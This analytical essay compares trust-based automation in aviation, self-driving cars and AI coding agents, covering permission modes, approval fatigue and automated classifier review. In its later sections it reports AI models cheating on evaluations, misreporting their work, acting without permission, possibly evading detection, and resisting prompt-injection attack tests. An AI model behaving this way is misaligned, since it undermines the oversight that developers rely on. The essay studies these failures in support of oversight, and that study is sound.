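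The history gives the argument some support. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides on aviation safety, states that the system was in development by 1983 and that pilots fiercely resisted it despite its potential to save lives. Lyons and colleagues found that test pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and less because it reliably prevented crashes. The pilots became much more accepting once they no longer feared that it would interfere.

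Nuisance activations can be a serious problem even for a system that prevents nearly every crash. *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System* tested a NASA version in over 60,000 simulated conditions, where it prevented 98.5% of collisions. But on data from more than 8,000 real flights, it would have activated unnecessarily on over 30% of them, especially around airports, where aircraft fly close to the ground to land. If the system took control on about every third flight, pilots would have good reason to switch it off, and an unexpected pull-up near an airport could itself be dangerous.

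For comparison, a test pilot told Fighter Sweep that his squadron had three nuisance pull-ups in 1,000 hours of flying with Auto-GCAS. If a flight lasts an hour and a half, that is about one per 220 flights. The comparison is rough because it relies on one pilot's recollection and involves a different kind of flying.

Adoption also faced obstacles other than trust. Koltai and colleagues found that some decision makers still believed good pilots don't crash, and that combat systems often got funding ahead of safety systems. Supporters therefore promoted Auto-GCAS as both a safety system and a combat system. According to Air Combat Command, Mapes, one of the system's advocates, calculated that each dollar spent would preserve $65 in aircraft. Cost savings finally sold the system, according to NLR.

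Institutions have also made the more recent decisions. Israel's defence ministry has signed a contract worth tens of millions of dollars to install a crash-prevention system on its F-16s, according to Maariv's *עסקה בעשרות מיליוני דולרים*. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) identifies the system as Auto-GCAS. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reports that the US Navy will also install it on two types of jet. An air force can order a system before its pilots trust it, but pilots can still defeat its purpose if they can turn it off.

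### What pilots' trust followed

Koltai and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots and asked them to mark their initial and final trust on a graph against how capable they thought the system was. The 11 who completed the graph generally started with less trust than they thought the system deserved and ended just below the line of ideal calibration. The pilots described this remaining scepticism as part of their training.

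That is good evidence that experience can overcome distrust, but weaker evidence that the pilots' trust was well calibrated. The graph compared their trust with how capable they thought the system was, so a pilot who misjudged the system could still have appeared well calibrated. The pilots had also helped develop or test the system, and Koltai and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made the results too positive.

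Operational pilots are a better test because they had not built the system. In *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*, Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the first year of a field study. The pilots generally received the system well and trusted it appropriately. Its reliable performance, including the lives it had saved, increased their trust, and they tended to attribute faults to hardware. They also said that activations had not damaged the system's reputation, which the researchers had not expected. This qualifies the acceptance argument, since at least in this group an activation did not automatically turn pilots against the system.

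Some influences on trust had little to do with performance. Before flying Auto-GCAS, test pilots trusted it more if they respected its engineers, and they preferred to hear about new technology from another pilot. Koltai and colleagues also heard gossip that the system didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it. By contrast, Lyons and his team later studied fighter pilots working with drones, and he told PsyPost that they found no evidence that a bad experience with one technology affected views of similar ones.

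Pilots' attitudes to help may also depend on what else could save them. *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports that opinions of cockpit aids varied widely among 13 pilots. Two with civilian experience thought private pilots would be more open to such help, and one pointed out that he had no ejection handles.

High trust can also be dangerous. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one said he had flown lower more comfortably with it. The display may encourage this. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point of automatic recovery. They warn the pilot, but they also show her exactly how much closer to the ground she can go. Test pilots disagreed about whether the chevrons should be on by default. Ho and colleagues also found that the chevrons could change how operational pilots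 fly.

### Trust before the flight and during the dive

A trust-gated version of Auto-GCAS would intervene more readily for pilots who trusted it. Several test pilots thought the system would help their colleagues but that they were too good to need it themselves. If one of them lost consciousness, he would get less protection because he had thought he didn't need it. A pilot who flew lower because he trusted the system would get more protection, which could encourage him to fly even lower.

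Unconscious pilots have no current attitude to the software, so even perfect sensors couldn't measure one. Conscious pilots may not notice the intervention either. Skoog told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that most pilots saved by the system didn't realise they had not been flying the aircraft.

Trust matters before the dive, when a pilot decides whether to leave the system on. The acceptance argument is therefore a reason for designers to earn pilots' trust, but not to measure it during a dive. The Auto-GCAS team earned it largely by making false alarms rare and using a recovery maneuver that pilots already knew. Before take-off, the relevant measure is how often pilots switch the system off, which an air force could record directly. During a dive, it is how much time remains to avoid a crash.

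The acceptance argument could support a momentary trust signal in one case, where a single unwanted takeover would make an operator disable the machine permanently. A designer might then accept a slightly worse decision now to keep her using it. But this only makes sense when the decision can wait. In the last 1.5 seconds of a dive, holding back to preserve a pilot's goodwill would probably kill her.

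### The argument from accountability

Another argument for trust is that a person who will be blamed when a machine fails should decide what to delegate to it. A machine that follows her trust appears to respect that. The death of Elaine Herzberg shows how differently blame and control can be divided between a person and a machine.

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over when necessary. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes in the United States, reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

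| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | The car's sensors detected Herzberg, but the software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian |
| 1.2 | The software recognised that a collision was imminent and began a one-second delay |
| 0.2 | The delay ended, and the car sounded an alert and began to slow down |
| 0.02 | Vasquez turned the wheel |

Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. Auto-GCAS waits for the same reason, but only while it still has time to recover. A car travelling at 44 mph and braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, needs about 28 metres to stop, so Uber's car would have had to start braking about 1.4 seconds before impact to stop short of Herzberg. On this estimate, Uber's software recognised the danger 0.2 seconds too late to stop. It then waited another second, during which the design relied on Vasquez to act, even though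 braking could still have reduced the speed of the impact.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone. It also blamed Uber for assessing risks inadequately, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about their complacency. It traced these failures to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking while the test software was driving. It had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings of operators at work.

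In 2019, prosecutors found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for a failure although she had limited control over the automated system. This protects the system and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash. Vasquez fits the description only partly. She could have braked at any time, and the NTSB put her inattention first. But she had no say over the one-second delay, the disabled emergency brakes or the smaller crew, and the people who did faced no criminal charges over the crash.

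### An explicit choice or an inferred attitude

A trust gate in the Uber car might have wrongly classified Vasquez's inattention as trust and given the car more freedom or issued fewer prompts. The estimator's designer would, in effect, have decided what she was willing to delegate, and she could still have taken the blame. Accountability is a reason to reject that arrangement, because the arrangement makes her responsible for more without asking her.

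A trust gate also returns control to uneasy operators, which spares them from answering for a machine they don't trust. This helps an operator who is too busy to say she is uneasy. However, an off switch offers the same protection whenever she has time to use it, and her choice leaves a record that investigators can examine later. She probably couldn't challenge an estimate that the car made from her gaze.

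Explicit choice is not enough by itself. If a company makes operators accept a warning at the start of each shift, the click may serve only as evidence against them. A choice carries more responsibility when the operator knows what the machine will do and has a workable alternative. An operator who doesn't know that the car waits a second before braking can't sensibly decide how closely to watch it.

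Philosophers and campaigners use the phrase "meaningful human control", which came from debates about autonomous weapons, for the kind of control that justifies holding someone responsible. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) proposes two conditions for it. "Tracking" requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts of the situation. "Tracing" requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and their own responsibility for its effects.

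Auto-GCAS can meet both conditions even while the pilot is unconscious. She has an obvious reason not to hit the ground, and the system acts on it. If she understood the system and left it on, investigators can trace the intervention to her choice as well as to the engineers'. A trust gate would track her attitude to the software rather than her reasons, and a sceptical pilot has as much reason to survive as a trusting one.

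Choosing in advance also removes much of the conflict between accountability and speed. The pilot can decide on the ground and let the machine act later without consulting her, as users of software agents do when they choose permission settings before a task starts. This works less well when she can't foresee the situation, and she still needs a way to reverse her decision.

### What European law requires of overseers

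Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) takes a similar approach to human oversight. Providers have to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the context, and they have to enable the overseer, as far as appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation;
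- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state.

The list doesn't require the overseer to trust the system or the system to estimate her trust. The item on automation bias treats over-reliance as a hazard, so a gate that counted inaction as trust and then gave the overseer less to do would be hard to reconcile with it. Article 14 doesn't prohibit trust gating outright. A provider could perhaps comply by explaining the gate and letting the overseer override it, but compliance would then depend on the override.

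Under Article 26, organisations using high-risk systems must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and must support them. These requirements are closer to comparative competence than to trust. They also make the organisation partly responsible, which matters after a case like Tempe.

The safe-state requirement is hard to meet for machines that act in emergencies. A user can usually stop an office program and leave things as they were, but stopping Auto-GCAS halfway through a pull-up leaves the aircraft close to the ground with a pilot who may not be able to fly it.

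These duties don't apply yet. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for many high-risk systems, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed it. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act itself lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules. Even then, Article 14 would not apply directly to an F-16 or to a test car like Uber's, because the Act excludes purely military systems, and cars and civil aircraft come under separate safety laws.

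## AI coding agents and permission to act

An AI coding agent is a language model that can edit files, run commands and use other software to carry out a programming task. A pilot decides once, before take-off, whether to leave Auto-GCAS on, while a developer working with a coding agent may have to make a similar decision hundreds of times a day. Most of the agent's actions are routine, but one command can delete a database or publish a password. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 survey in which 31% of developers used AI agents, and a smaller one from April 2026 in which 59% did.

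Since the agent does most of the work, the question of control becomes which of its actions need the developer's permission.

### Four ways to give permission

| Method | Who decides | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Approval of each action | The developer, whenever the agent asks | She stops reading the requests |
| Standing rules | The developer, in advance, for a whole class of actions | The class includes actions she didn't foresee |
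| Unrestricted access | The agent | Nothing catches its mistakes |
| Automated review | A second piece of software, before the action runs | It misjudges the danger or what she wanted |

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, lets developers choose how much it can do without their approval. According to Anthropic's documentation, in Manual mode the agent stops for approval before most edits, commands and uses of the network. Developers can add rules that allow particular commands, block them or always require a prompt. In "bypass permissions" mode, the agent runs almost everything immediately, although blocking rules still apply. In auto mode, a second AI model, called a classifier, reviews actions in place of the developer and allows or blocks them. In plan mode, the agent studies the code and proposes changes, but normally can't make them until the developer approves the plan.

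Users of other companies' agents face similar choices. OpenAI's Codex, for example, has an Auto-review mode and a Full Access mode. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) cite Michael and Roesner, who compared five commercial agents and found that users often have to choose between burdensome manual approval and automated decisions they can't easily inspect or control.

Standing rules, which allow some commands in advance, can be much broader than they look. Permission to run Python, for instance, covers whatever a Python program can do, including deleting files. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, almost half of the people using Claude Code from the command line had written a standing rule, and that many of these rules allowed nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

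None of these methods estimates the developer's trust, but some research proposals come close. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system that uses a developer's decisions and feedback to learn when an agent should ask for more input. Another system predicts whether someone would permit access to data, based on past decisions and the context. Both depend on past approvals showing what the person wants.

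Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so permission systems shouldn't treat it as a stable preference. Practitioners' decisions depended on how risky an action was, how far its effects reached, whether it fitted the task, where the agent was running and how familiar they were with the agent, and a simple count of approvals includes almost none of this information.

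### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported that experienced users supervised Claude Code differently from new ones. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops.

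Anthropic suggests that auto-approval rose because people trust the agent more as they see it succeed. Interruptions rose too, which it suggests may be because people change how they supervise the agent. New users check each action beforehand, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The two explanations are compatible, since a developer probably needs some trust in the agent before she stops approving every step.

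A trust gate's treatment of these experienced users would depend on which behavior it measured. OPTIMo counted interventions as evidence of low trust, so a similar estimator would rate these users as less trusting and reduce the agent's autonomy. An estimator based on auto-approvals would rate them as more trusting and increase the agent's autonomy.

Interruptions are an ambiguous signal because people interrupt for different reasons. In a sample of 500,000, people interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much 17% of the time. Others already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If the same proportions apply to experienced users, they corrected or informed the agent in only about 3% of turns. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*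 stresses that experienced users grant more freedom without intervening much more often. That is also fair, since they did not interrupt 91% of turns.

The rise in interruptions from 5% to 9% of turns may reflect longer turns rather than closer attention, since turns can last longer when nobody has to approve each step. At a constant rate of interruption per minute, a user with a 5% chance of interrupting one turn would have an almost 10% chance of interrupting a turn twice as long. Anthropic adds that experienced users may attempt harder tasks, which would need more human input.

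The product's default setting makes the rise in auto-approval harder to interpret. At the time, Claude Code required approval for each action unless the user changed the setting. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) also records this default, which applied to running commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder. Because everyone started with this setting, users could only move towards more autonomy. Someone who would have chosen auto-approval on the first day counted as a cautious user until she found the option. Anthropic acknowledges that part of the change may come from people adjusting the product to suit them. Randomly giving new users different defaults would help to separate this effect from growing trust.

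The most experienced users were also unusually heavy users. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared on 18 February 2026, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day or more. These people may have wanted to give the agent more autonomy from the start than someone who used it once a week.

Wu and colleagues also found personal differences in a survey of 203 developers. The autonomy that developers said they gave their agents varied much more between people than between development activities. If developers set autonomy mainly by the stakes or the agent's reliability at each activity, one would expect larger differences between activities. The pattern looks more like an effect of trust propensity, although the developers may also have worked on projects with very different risks.

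### Approval fatigue

Users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts for individual actions but rejected 39% of the plans it presented, according to Anthropic's August announcement. Anthropic thinks the 97% suggests that many people click without reading. That may be true, but a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of the actions if 97% were acceptable. The higher rejection rate for plans doesn't show which explanation is right, because rejecting a plan is a normal way to ask for changes, even when nothing in it is dangerous.

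Measuring attention requires prompts with a known right answer, so Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor and gave them coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no harm. The testers stopped the command in 143 cases (13.6%), while auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%).

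Anthropic's counts also show how far the two overlapped:

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier blocked it | 137 | 800 |
| Classifier allowed it | 6 | 110 |

If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943 commands, six more than the classifier alone. In medical imaging, combining humans and machines helped when they were good at different cases. Here the testers caught about 5% of what the classifier missed, a small gain for having a person read every prompt.

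The testers also got worse during a session. They stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. The testers approved almost every prompt, so a trust gate that counted approvals would have registered high trust, when they were mostly paying less attention.

Removing the prompts at that stage would lose little protection, since a tester would have stopped only one dangerous command in twenty. But that low rate means the human check has failed, and a gate that only removes the prompts leaves nothing in their place.

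These results have several limits. Anthropic was studying its own product, shortly before making auto mode the default. The testers were working outside their own projects, where a bad command couldn't damage anything they cared about. Like the evacuation participants who may have guessed that the smoke was fake, they had little reason to worry. A developer who sees a command aimed at her own database might read it more carefully. But the testers also knew that someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Testers who clicked quickly may also have been more likely to reach 50 prompts, in which case fatigue explains only part of the drop from 17% to 5%.

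Independent studies support the same conclusion, though their measurements are weaker. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may only be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but the result casts doubt on whether warning people is enough.

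*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that missing or inadequate user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking. In 31, the permission prompt didn't reveal what the command would do, and some reports involved both problems. A prompt may name a setup script, for example, without showing the dangerous commands inside it. Because the reports cover only cases where something went wrong, they can show how failures happen but not how often.

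In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people are better protected when they write rules for an agent in advance. The participants, who had no professional software background, supervised a simulated agent that sometimes went beyond their requests. Some approved each action, some had automated review, and some wrote rules about consequences such as spending money or deleting things. According to Salerno and colleagues' summary of the results from 113 participants, participants' own rules blocked less overreach than either alternative, and a person explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions while the agent was running. Even when a rule tells the agent to ask first, the answer depends on whether the person is paying attention.

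### What automated review checks

Anthropic first offered auto mode as an optional preview. *Auto mode for Claude Code* described the preview as a middle path between frequent approvals and no checks, and warned that it might still allow some risky actions. On 14 August 2026, auto mode became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. In October, Anthropic announced that it would extend the default to most Claude apps. By late November, interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor started in auto mode on every plan, although users and administrators could change this. Sessions at some organisations with health-data restrictions still started in Manual.

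The review works in stages, which Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains:

1. Fixed rules let through actions that only read information. Edits inside the project folder also go ahead, because version control lets the developer review them later.
2. The classifier makes a quick yes-or-no check of most other actions and leans towards blocking.
3. If the quick check flags an action, the classifier looks again and reasons about it before deciding.
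4. When it blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way to continue.

The classifier receives the developer's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, so a persuasive one can't affect its decision. By default it blocks mass deletion in cloud storage, changes to live production systems and other actions with similarly serious consequences. Whether an action goes ahead therefore depends mainly on how much harm it could do, whether it is reversible and whether the developer authorised it, and little on how readily she has approved actions in the past.

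The classifier's hardest task is determining what the developer authorised. In Anthropic's early tests, it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had exceeded its authorisation. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly range from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the developer as having consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up code as permission to overwrite the project's shared history, or treat one earlier approval as permission to repeat the action.

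This is the same kind of mistake as treating past approvals as trust. Anthropic now requires more explicit consent, according to its documentation. A developer who wants to clear a block has to name the action and what specifically makes it dangerous, and her approval normally allows that action only once.

The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees. If 10 in every 10,000 actions were dangerous (an invented figure) and the classifier caught 89% of them, as in the later study, it would make about 9 correct blocks and 40 wrong ones, so only 18% of its blocks would be right. If each block stopped work until a person answered, developers would soon start clicking through those prompts as well. But the agent usually just tries another approach, so a wrong block does little harm.

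Of the same 10 dangerous actions, a reviewer as inattentive as the average tester would let through 8.6, and the classifier would let through 1.1. A reviewer who reliably caught 95% would let through 0.5, so replacing her with the classifier would more than double the number that get through. Anthropic accepts this point and calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for people who approve every action carefully. The right choice depends on comparative competence, meaning how well the available human reviews actions compared with the classifier.

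### Returning decisions to the developer

After three blocked actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and the agent goes back to asking for permission. Repeated blocks can mean that the agent keeps trying to do something the developer wouldn't want, or that the classifier lacks context about her project. Either is a reasonable cause for involving her, and the system doesn't need to estimate her trust to do so.

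An operator asked to approve a blocked action may have been doing something else for an hour. Like the driver of a Level 3 car, she needs time to catch up, although the agent can usually wait. Auto mode resumes even if she approves the action without thinking. In an automated run with nobody present, the software denies the blocked action and lets the agent continue with its other work.

Auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. In its February study, Anthropic described these stops as an important kind of oversight. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which suggests it had some ability to recognise uncertainty. The new default weakens this kind of oversight while adding another check, and a test that counts only dangerous commands wouldn't measure the harm from asking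 fewer questions.

For high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, Anthropic still advises developers to review the agent's actions themselves. This divides control according to the stakes, but it works only if the developer reads those actions carefully. Automated review could make careful reading more likely by leaving her with three serious prompts a day instead of three hundred routine ones. The experiment with paid testers doesn't show whether people read more carefully when prompts are rare.

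### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared manual-approval and auto-mode sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. An AI model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had explicitly asked for it. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a production database. The figure for flagged sessions in auto mode was 2.4%.

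These percentages don't show how often harm occurs across all sessions, for much the same reason that crash counts didn't show how often Autopilot crashed. If the pipeline flagged 100 of every 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 10,000 auto mode sessions, there would be 6.3 serious cases per 10,000 manual sessions and 7.2 per 10,000 auto mode sessions. Manual approval would look safer in that case, as it would whenever the pipeline flagged auto mode sessions more than 2.6 times as often as manual ones.

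The comparison needs the true flagging rates, which may favour auto mode even more strongly. It also needs to account for who used each mode, because people had to opt in to auto mode at the time and may have used it for different work. The model's grades could be wrong more often for one mode than the other. Auto mode also lets the agent work for longer, so comparing the modes per completed task might give a different result from comparing them per session.

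Anthropic commissioned an outside company, Trajectory Labs, to test whether malicious instructions hidden in material that an agent reads could make it act against its user. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode. However, only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with permission checks bypassed, so there was almost nothing for auto mode to improve. The benefit of automated review was clearer with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with Full Access and 5.83% with Auto-review, a reduction of about two-thirds. OpenAI had released a newer version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the results.

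None of the 720 attempts succeeded, which is reassuring, but the researchers repeated 72 scenarios ten times each. The true success rate could plausibly be as high as 0.4% if every attempt were independent, or 4% if repeating a scenario always gave the same result, and neither figure covers new kinds of attack.

### What evaluated reliability can support

If approvals are poor evidence, a developer might base an agent's autonomy on tests of its ability instead. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, reports a common measure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. METR's June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how uncertain the result can be:

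| How METR treated cheating | Estimated horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using methods not allowed in the task. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes extracted hidden information about the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in this model than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. It considers none of the three estimates robust.

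Someone deciding what an agent may do alone needs to know how likely it is to finish the job and how likely it is to use means she hasn't allowed, so the cheating is useful information. A single time horizon either combines these two likelihoods or leaves one out. Even with an undisputed horizon of 11 hours, the agent would fail half of the tasks of that length. That failure rate may be acceptable for a draft she can throw away but not for a change to a payment system.

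Small chances of overstepping also add up over a long task. If 0.1% of an agent's actions went beyond its permission, and the actions were independent, the chance of at least one such action in a session of 200 would be

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 18\%$$

More capable agents don't necessarily overstep less often. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns* reports that the model was better than its predecessors at completing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

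A developer who judged that model by its finished work would probably have trusted it more than the previous one, even though the case for letting it act alone was weaker. Its inaccurate reports would also have made her misplaced trust harder to correct. To check what such an agent did, she needs a log that the agent doesn't write.

Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that there is a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when it meets an obstacle. More questions aren't always safer, because an agent that asks about every obstacle would bring back approval fatigue.

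Good test results alone can't settle the matter. METR was somewhat reassured because OpenAI had found GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour and told METR about it. But METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to evade detection. METR also notes that OpenAI had to approve the post before publication and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust oversight. OpenAI states in a September revision to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability across settings.

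Evaluations can support narrower permissions, such as letting an agent edit files in one project after tests on similar ones, but they are less useful for deciding whether it should have access to everything on a developer's computer. When Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them grant more autonomy, most wanted agents to do the work reliably, but more than half of the responses also called for agents that are bounded, observable or reversible.

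Limiting an agent's actions or making them reversible mainly reduces the harm from each error, $c_M$ in the expected-loss benchmark. If backups make a mistake one-hundredth as harmful, the agent can make a hundred times as many mistakes for the same expected loss. The test system in *Shall We Approve?* (2026) applies this idea to single commands by undoing any that the reviewer blocks and telling the agent why. Reversibility is a good reason to give an agent more freedom with restorable files than with passwords, because restoring a backup won't retrieve a password the agent has already sent to someone.
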